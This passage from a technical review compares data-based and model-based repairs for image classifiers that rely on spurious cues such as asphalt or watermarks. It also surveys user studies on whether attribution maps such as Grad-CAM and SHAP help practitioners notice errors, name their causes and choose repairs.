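- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters each image until the model changes its answer. If a teacher judges that the true class has stayed the same, the altered image joins the training set with its original label.

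Averaging their results over the nine datasets gives:

| Repair | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

Delzer and Bender conclude that methods based on explanations generally do better than those without them, and that CFKD, which Bender helped develop, is the most consistent. CFKD came first on six of the nine datasets. It repairs the data by adding images.

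Explanations may not account for the whole difference, though. The researchers gave P-ClArC and RR-ClArC the true group labels, so neither method needed an attribution map to find the cue. When they instead obtained the labels by clustering attribution maps with spectral relevance analysis, they got usable results for only five of the nine datasets. On those five, RR-ClArC's average group accuracy was 75.8%, compared with 79.1% with the true labels. In the watermark data, only 20% of the images that the clustering assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there.

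CFKD needs a teacher but no group labels. In this study, the teacher was a second model trained on balanced data, which an engineer with a biased dataset wouldn't have. A human expert in its place would have had to judge four altered versions of each of 1,000 images. If the expert already knew the cue, marking it in the 1,000 originals would take a quarter as many decisions.

The test also put DFR at a disadvantage. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender retrained the last layer on images the network had already seen. In most cases the network already classified all 32 of them correctly, so the last layer had almost nothing left to learn. For images of ovarian follicles, each group had 93 training images, and the network still misclassified some of them. DFR raised average group accuracy there from 72.5% to 82.7%. CFKD reached 83.9%, but the difference means little with only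 about 150 test images.

Group DRO has also done much better elsewhere. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists Group DRO's worst-group accuracy as 91.4% on Waterbirds, where most waterbirds appear in front of water, and 88.9% on a hair-colour task in which few of the blond people are men. In *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), unrepaired models had worst-group accuracies of 40.0% and 35.6% on the same tasks. The models come from separate experiments, so the differences give only a rough estimate of the repair's effect.

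Two other recent studies report better results with explanations or attribution. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) trained models on data with planted cues and taught them the correct reasons for each label. On all three datasets, this worked better than a gradient penalty or training without explanations. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) uses attribution to guide changes to a model's weights. With a small set of cleaned examples, it brought accuracy on images with the cue close to accuracy on clean images, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced the model's reliance on the cue only slightly. Each paper tested its own method.

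A shortage of validation examples affects every method that requires tuning. With two validation images in a group, the measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so the model that scores best may have done so by chance. On the follicle images, which had somewhat larger validation groups, Delzer and Bender used the validation set to select a P-ClArC model, which had an average group accuracy of 76.6% on the test images. Changing one setting would have raised this to 81.1%.

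### When a repair does harm

Removing a spurious cue can make a model less accurate. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) proves this for linear models with too little training data to determine every feature's weight, and reports similar results for neural networks on toxic comments and photographs of faces.

A made-up example shows how it happens. Suppose the correct rule is $y = x_1 + x_2$, and a third feature, $c$, is a spurious cue. There is one training example, with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, $c = 1$ and $y = 1$. Many sets of weights fit it, and training chooses the one with the smallest sum of squares, which is 0.5 for $x_1$, 0 for $x_2$ and 0.5 for $c$. Without the cue, the weights are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Now take two groups of test cases with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, so that the right answer is 1:

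| Group | Error with the cue | Error after removing the cue | Error after adding one training example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c = 1$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| $c = -1$ | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

Removing the cue helps the second group but harms the first, because the model never learned to use $x_2$ and the cue partly made up for that in the first group. The last column shows the result of keeping the cue and adding one training example from the second group. The smallest weights that fit both examples are 1, 1 and 0, so the model learns the right rule and stops using the cue. In this case the data repair is better for both groups.

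Khani and Liang show that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when each label occurs equally often with each value of the feature. Removing the feature can also make a model more sensitive to other spurious features. They propose robust self-training, which they found could remove the feature without reducing overall accuracy.

*Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) likewise argues that some apparently spurious correlations help a model generalise if the data has the right distribution. Its method changes a single weight after training and requires no group labels.

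More often, a repair helps one group at another's expense. *Elastic Representation* (2025) observes that average accuracy usually falls when worst-group accuracy rises. On one version of the tissue data, CFKD left average group accuracy at 75.4% but reduced worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. The repair that reversed the toxicity classifier's bias is another example.

### Comparing the two routes

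| | Changing the data | Changing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Mostly the time to collect, outline or edit examples, then retraining | From minutes for a last layer to long searches for good settings |
| Access | Requires the training data and the means to retrain | Requires the weights and usually some labelled examples |
| Group labels | Necessary for balancing existing data; easy to record for new photographs | Necessary for many methods, and for checking all of them |
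| Side effects | Signs of editing can become new cues, and the model can overfit the chosen errors | The model can lose useful evidence or switch to another cue |
| After retraining | Lasts if the examples stay in the training set | Disappears unless the team repeats it |

Some model repairs need very little compute. In Delzer and Bender's tests, P-ClArC typically took one or two minutes once the engineer had chosen the settings, and DFR typically needed only a few passes through a small dataset. RR-ClArC sometimes took more than 200 passes for each combination of settings, and the best combination differed even between two versions of the same dataset. CFKD, the most computationally demanding method they tested, also required training a network to generate images.

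How long a repair lasts matters most for models that a team updates regularly. Corrected labels and new photographs carry over to the next version, whatever its design, but new last-layer weights are lost when the team trains a new network. P-ClArC is even more fragile, because further training of the layers before the projection can move the cue to a different direction and undo the repair. A penalty on attributions lasts as long as it stays in the training program, but someone also has to mark the cue in new images.

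One clear advantage of model repairs is that they can work when the engineer has no access to the original training data, as with another company's model. A penalty may also be the practical choice when people can easily mark the cue but can't break its link with the label. For example, a hospital can outline the tags on its X-rays but can't collect scans of healthy patients from a ward that only treats sick ones.

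### A worked decision

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An engineer suspects that asphalt makes a classifier label boats on trailers as cars, and collects 90 new photographs in which the classifier makes this mistake. Replacing the asphalt with grass corrects 54 of them (60%). Changing an equally large area elsewhere in the same photographs corrects 5 (6%). Asphalt therefore contributes to many of the errors, but probably not all of them.

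The engineer then takes 200 photographs of boats on asphalt and 200 of cars away from roads, and tries three changes:

- **Control:** add 400 ordinary photographs to the training set and retrain the whole network.
- **Data repair:** add the 400 new photographs instead and retrain the whole network.
- **Model repair:** retrain only the last layer, using the 400 new photographs and 400 ordinary ones that the network hasn't seen.

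The control shows how much of any improvement comes from simply having more data. The engineer trains each version five times, chooses settings on a validation set with 100 photographs per group, and tests the results on another 200 per group from different car parks and marinas. With 200 photographs, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about three percentage points. The last column below assumes that 1,000 photographs in normal use include 450 boats on water, 50 boats on asphalt, 450 cars on asphalt and 50 cars elsewhere:

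| Version | Boats on water | Boats on asphalt | Cars on asphalt | Cars elsewhere | Errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 10% | 98% | 88% | 78 |
| Control | 96% | 14% | 98% | 88% | 76 |
| Model repair | 92% | 68% | 92% | 90% | 93 |
| Data repair | 96% | 78% | 96% | 92% | 51 |

Both repairs make the classifier much better at recognizing boats on asphalt, but the model repair increases the total number of errors because it slightly worsens performance on the two most common groups. The data repair is the better choice here.

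Before releasing the new version, the engineer should repeat the intervention test. If replacing the asphalt now changes about as many labels as the control edit does, the classifier has mostly stopped using the asphalt. The same test on the trailer's wheels would show whether the classifier has switched to another cue. Overall accuracy can hide this kind of fault. When Idahl and colleagues removed every negative review containing "movie" from a training set, the resulting model correctly classified only 47.5% of the test reviews with that word. Fewer than 3.3% of the reviews were affected, so the fault would barely have changed the overall score.

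If the engineer couldn't retrain the whole network, the decision would depend on how the classifier is used. With these accuracies, retraining the last layer reduces total errors only if at least 15% of boats are on asphalt. A company that photographs boats at a marina should probably keep the original model, while one that monitors traffic on a coastal road should use the repaired model.

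## Do people make better repair decisions when they see attributions?

Nobody seems to have shown that people make better repair decisions when they see attributions. Researchers have mostly tested easier tasks, such as judging whether a prediction is wrong. In the two studies that looked most closely at how practitioners choose repairs, nobody carried out a repair.

A good repair depends on noticing that a prediction is wrong, identifying the cause, and choosing what to change. For the boat on its trailer, that means seeing that "car" is wrong, working out that the asphalt caused the error, and deciding whether to collect new photographs or retrain the last layer. An engineer can do one of these well and another badly, for example by correctly identifying the asphalt as the cause but then retraining the last layer, which increased the total number of errors in the worked example.

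### Noticing that a prediction is wrong

On a labelled test set, a program can find the errors by comparing predictions with labels. People need help finding errors mainly when a model is in use and nobody knows the right answer yet.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations provide that help. They recruited 950 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and divided them among 19 experiments. Many experiments used photographs of birds because most people can't tell similar species apart. The researchers also hid the predicted species' names, so participants had to rely on the explanations.

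They tested Grad-CAM and three models that produce their own explanations. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of a photograph, which gives it a heat map. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the photograph with patches from training photographs. Participants saw one prediction at a time with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct:

| Explanation | Right predictions judged correct | Wrong predictions judged correct |
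|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

With Grad-CAM, people accepted wrong predictions almost as often as right ones (67% versus about 72%). Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 bird photographs correctly. At these rates, people would reject 33 of the 100 wrong predictions, but also 248 of the 900 right ones. Only 12% of the predictions they rejected would be wrong, which is hardly better than the 10% they would get by rejecting at random.

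Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, meaning that people tend to believe a prediction when they are given an explanation for it. But the experiment can't show that the maps made anyone more trusting, because it had no group without explanations. Such a group would have had nothing to judge, since the species names were hidden. Participants may instead have believed the predictions because they assumed the model was usually right.

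In a harder version, participants saw explanations for four candidate species side by side and picked the one they thought was correct. With Grad-CAM, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the model was right and 26.4% of the time when it was wrong. Guessing would give 25%. When the model was wrong, they could identify the species it had chosen more often, 53.6% of the time. This makes sense because an attribution map contains information about the model's answer, and someone who can't identify the bird can't check that answer independently.

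Participants still valued explanations. On average, they said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate in a low-risk use, such as identifying birds for education, or 10.9 points more accurate in a high-risk one, such as self-driving cars. Users' preference for an explanation tool is therefore weak evidence that it helps them.

#### Similar photographs

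People may get more help from seeing similar cases. Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2022), in *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, had 501 people play an online game in which they decided whether to pick mushrooms for a stew. An imaginary phone app showed each player a model's predictions in one of four forms:

- the predictions alone;
- the predictions with a similar photograph of each predicted species, chosen by how the model represents the images;
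- the predictions with Grad-CAM maps;
- the predictions with maps labelled with concepts that people would recognise.

The similar photographs improved players' decisions the most. All three kinds of explanation seemed to work best when they gave players a reason to doubt a wrong prediction or to trust a right one. The researchers conclude that Grad-CAM may be less useful to ordinary users than people expect.

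*Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, the team's account of the project, explains why they separated the methods. In two earlier experiments, with 410 and 328 people, they had shown similar photographs and Grad-CAM maps together, and players who saw both made better decisions than players who saw neither. But art festival visitors who took part in one of the experiments said they had mostly looked at the photographs. If the researchers had stopped there, they might have credited Grad-CAM with an improvement that came from the photographs.

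The photographs also helped by letting players compare the caps and stems of two mushrooms, which they could do without learning why the model made its prediction. The experiment shows that examples help people decide whether to accept a prediction, which is a different task from finding the cause of an error, as an engineer must.

The evidence from medicine is more favourable to attribution maps. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 healthcare practitioners analysed chest X-rays with an AI system's advice. Written explanations led them to rely on the advice too much, and adding saliency maps reduced this overreliance. Because this benefit came from partly undoing the harm of another explanation, it doesn't establish that maps are better than no explanation.

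In the earlier experiments with 54 and 200 people, maps also made people more doubtful about faulty classifiers as a whole, but not enough to reject them reliably.

### Naming the cause

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists explore a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Five used SHAP. The other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so users can read each feature's contribution directly from the model.

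The researchers had planted faults in the data, which came from the 1994 US census. They then asked participants about the relationship between income and each affected feature:

| Fault | What was wrong with the data | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled missing values | The age of 10% of the high earners was set to the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Two columns held the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
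| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours were grouped into four broad bands | 3 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Federal employees appeared under three different names | 1 of 11 |

Participants had 44 chances to find one of these faults and succeeded in 11 (25%). The questions also made the task easier by pointing to the affected columns, which an engineer starting from a list of errors would have to find first.

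Ten participants recognised that the data might be out of date, but the researchers had asked them directly whether a model trained on 1994 data would still work. In an exercise closer to choosing a repair, participants looked at explanations for 20 people whom the model had misclassified and tried to suggest ways to improve its accuracy. Kaur and colleagues report that 8 of the 11 succeeded, but we can't tell from this whether their suggestions would have worked.

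The researchers also surveyed 197 data scientists. Participants had standard tutorials, but few could accurately describe what the plots showed. They tended to favour deploying the model even when they had noticed something suspicious or the researchers had shown them manipulated explanations that made no sense. More experienced data scientists did this less.

No participants looked for the faults without SHAP or a GAM, so the study can't show whether these tools helped. Participants did better with one tool than the other, but each tool explained a different model, which may account for some of the difference.

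#### Adding a comparison group

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, ran an experiment that included the missing comparison. They recreated the fault in the age column and recruited 80 people online, 20 for each type of information. Each question showed scatter plots of 1,000 people from a dataset, and the participant judged whether the dataset had the fault. Each participant answered 15 practice questions with feedback, then 15 test questions without it.

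A second experiment asked whether a model's output would rise if one feature increased. This question matters when choosing a repair, because an engineer who plans to change a feature needs to know which way the output will move. The percentages are the share of test questions that people answered correctly:

| Information shown | Is the missing-value fault present? | Will the output rise? |
|---|---|---|
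| SHAP | 67.4% | 41.4% |
| GAM | 64.4% | 45.7% |
| LIME | 48.0% | 69.4% |
| No explanation | 40.7% | 48.6% |

People who saw SHAP values were 27 percentage points more accurate at detecting the fault than people who saw only the model's predictions. This difference probably exaggerates the benefit, because the predictions-only group did worse than random guessing. They may have learned a misleading rule during practice. The SHAP group did 17 points better than random guessing.

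The ranking reversed for the other question, how changing a feature would affect the output. LIME was the only method that helped, and people who saw SHAP values did no better than chance. Chen and colleagues point out that a positive SHAP value doesn't imply that increasing the feature will increase the output, as the impossibility results would also lead us to expect. An engineer could use SHAP to find a faulty column and then wrongly predict from the same scores what changing it would do.

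The researchers had also trained programs to answer the same questions from the same information, to screen explanation methods before testing them on people. With SHAP values, a program detected the missing-value fault 63.2% of the time from one data point, 84% from 10 and 99.8% from 100. With 100 predictions and no explanations, it detected the fault 58.2% of the time. Someone who studies errors one at a time would therefore probably miss this kind of fault, even with accurate attributions.

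Given SHAP values for 1,000 data points, the program was right every time, while people were right about two-thirds of the time. The plots contained enough information to answer the question, but many people could not extract it. Their task was also easier than an engineer's, because they only had to say whether one particular fault was present and could practise beforehand.

### Choosing what to change

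#### Eighteen practitioners and a faulty bird classifier

In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) gave 18 machine-learning practitioners a faulty classifier of ten bird species in hour-long sessions. In the scenario, an intern had built the classifier and left, and the participant had to decide whether it was ready for use and what to improve. Six participants had built at most one computer-vision model, five had less than four years of experience with such models, and seven had more.

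The researchers had chosen the training photographs so that the classifier would learn bad rules. For example, every training photograph of a gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and no photograph of another species did. The monk parakeet was the only green bird. The pine grosbeaks in training were red males, so the classifier failed on yellow females.

Participants explored the classifier with an interactive tool that let them click on a cell of the confusion matrix to see its photographs and their SmoothGrad maps. The tool also listed the features that the classifier seemed to use most often, such as "cactus". The researchers had obtained these features by asking online workers to describe the highlighted regions. Another page described the features an expert would use to recognise each species.

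A participant scored one point for identifying a fault and proposing a relevant correction, or half a point for the fault alone. Two-thirds of participants identified faults. On average, participants found 3.5 faults and corrections, and the most successful found seven. Participants were much less likely to look for bad rules behind correct answers, and usually did so only when the researchers prompted them or they came across one while investigating an error.

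The proposed repairs were often specific. Five participants suggested adding classes, for instance by separating male and female pine grosbeaks. Three blamed how the images were prepared, such as a resolution too low to show the differences between species. Balayn and colleagues considered these ideas more precise than those from earlier interviews, when practitioners had fewer explanations to work with. However, the earlier interviews used a different task, and the main study had no group without explanations.

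The experiment also can't show whether the tool helped people choose between changing the data and changing the model, because the researchers had put all the faults in the data. Some participants blamed every failure on the data or its preparation and never mentioned the model's structure or training settings. Balayn and colleagues suggest that the tool may have encouraged this by displaying a lot of data. This habit didn't lower participants' scores in the experiment, but if the model had had too strong a penalty on large weights, it could have led them to collect photographs they didn't need.

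Participants also misread the attributions in ways that led to wrong repairs. Some assumed that the maps highlighted relevant areas when a prediction was correct and irrelevant areas when it was wrong. Others settled on a cause after looking at very few photographs and planned a correction without checking it. Only two participants asked how the program computed the maps.

One participant kept worrying that correcting one error would create another elsewhere in the confusion matrix. The researchers treat the worry as an obstacle because it stopped the participant from learning much from the tool. The worry is sensible, though, since repairs often improve results for one group while making them worse for another.

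#### How practitioners say they choose

In *Faulty or Ready?* (2023), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues studied how practitioners work without a special tool. They interviewed 18 people, all with at least three years' experience in industry or public organisations, about an imaginary model that recognises rooms for blind people. The interviewers showed them the model's accuracy, a confusion matrix and some example photographs, and asked what they would do before putting it into use.

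The most experienced participants worked by elimination. They started with the model's structure and simple statistics about the data, such as how many examples each class had, then considered image preparation and training settings. They examined the content of the photographs only as a last resort. One said, "Looking at the images is the last step." Less experienced participants usually started with the data, partly because they did not know how to improve the model.

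The choice between fixing the data and fixing the model depended heavily on what each person knew how to change. Practical considerations also mattered. One participant said that paying online workers for more data is cheaper than paying an expert to redesign a model, but that with medical scans, which are so scarce, changing the model may be the only option. Another found it easier to change the loss than to add data. These are good reasons to prefer a repair, but they don't help identify the cause of an error.

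Only three of the 18 described testing a hypothesis before trying to fix the fault. One of them would hide everything except the suspected feature and see whether the model became more confident. Most of the others would try a fix, retrain the model and check whether it had improved. That can work, but without a control, an improvement is weak evidence that they had identified the cause correctly.

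Saliency maps were almost the only explanation method participants mentioned. Participants used the maps to look for faults in the data, check a model before release, and show clients that it worked. Some experts judged the maps by their overall shape. One said that very small highlighted areas were a sign of overtraining. Such rules of thumb may be useful, but they were not tested in the interviews. Another participant stopped looking at the maps once a model reached 99.9% accuracy. Anyone who does this would miss a spurious cue that works equally well on the test set.

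The researchers used the interviews to compile a list of questions that practitioners ask when handling failures. One was "Should I focus on the data or algorithm and training hyperparameters?" Balayn and colleagues say that little research has examined how practitioners answer this question or what tools could help. Participants only described how they work, and nobody repaired the imaginary model, so the study can't show which of their approaches was best.

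### Are attributions better than looking at examples?

Stephen Casper, a researcher in AI safety, objects that nobody has shown attribution to be better than inspecting test examples. This is a serious objection, because error analysis tools usually show the examples too. An engineer who opens a heat map of a boat beside a road also sees the photograph, and may have noticed the pattern without the map. Engineers could also look at more photographs in the time it takes to learn to read attributions.

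Most of the studies above can't answer the objection, since they had no suitable comparison:

| Study | Task | Participants | Comparison without attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Noticing errors | 950 | None |
| Humer and colleagues | Noticing errors | 501 | Predictions alone, or with similar photographs |
| Kaur and colleagues | Naming causes | 11 observed, 197 surveyed | None |
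| Chen and colleagues | Detecting one known fault | 80 | Data and predictions alone |
| Balayn and colleagues (2022) | Naming causes and proposing repairs | 18 | None |
| Balayn and colleagues (2023) | Describing how to choose repairs | 18 | None |

The mushroom experiment supports Casper, since seeing similar photographs helped people more than Grad-CAM did. But the players were deciding whether to trust individual predictions, whereas an engineer already knows which predictions are wrong and wants to know why.

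The missing-value experiment is the best evidence that attributions help. Both groups saw data from the same kind of faulty and normal datasets, and the group that also saw SHAP values did better. The nine graduate students who looked for planted artefacts also did better with integrated gradients than with influential training examples alone. They did best with a method that combined the two, so feature attributions may be most useful for showing people what to look for in the training examples.

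These results answer the objection only for some planted faults. LIME gave no clear benefit in the missing-value experiment, so we can't conclude that attribution in general helps. The influential examples in the student trial were training examples, whereas Casper means test examples. In both experiments, the comparison group lacked a good way to inspect examples, such as errors sorted into groups and shown beside similar inputs that the model got right. Someone who saw the boats on trailers arranged this way might notice the asphalt in a few minutes.

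### Measuring the repair itself

None of the studies in the table measured the quality of a finished repair. The DeepFuse study did, but its engineers might have done just as well by approving the tool's suggested boundaries without studying the attention maps, so the result is evidence for the tool as a whole rather than for the attention maps alone.

A direct test would randomly assign engineers to two groups and give everyone the same set of faulty models. Both groups would get the error counts and photographs, sorted in the same way, but only one would get attributions. Half of the models should have a data fault and half a model fault, so that an engineer who always asks for more data doesn't look good at diagnosis. Everyone would have the same time and computing power, with the time needed to compute the attributions counted in the total.

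The researchers would then measure the repaired models' accuracy on new data, for both common and rare groups. They should also record which cause each engineer named, because a good repair can follow from a wrong diagnosis. If each engineer repaired one model and the resulting accuracies had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, 25 engineers in each group would give about an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point benefit. That is more people than took part in either study by Balayn and colleagues, but far fewer than played the mushroom game.
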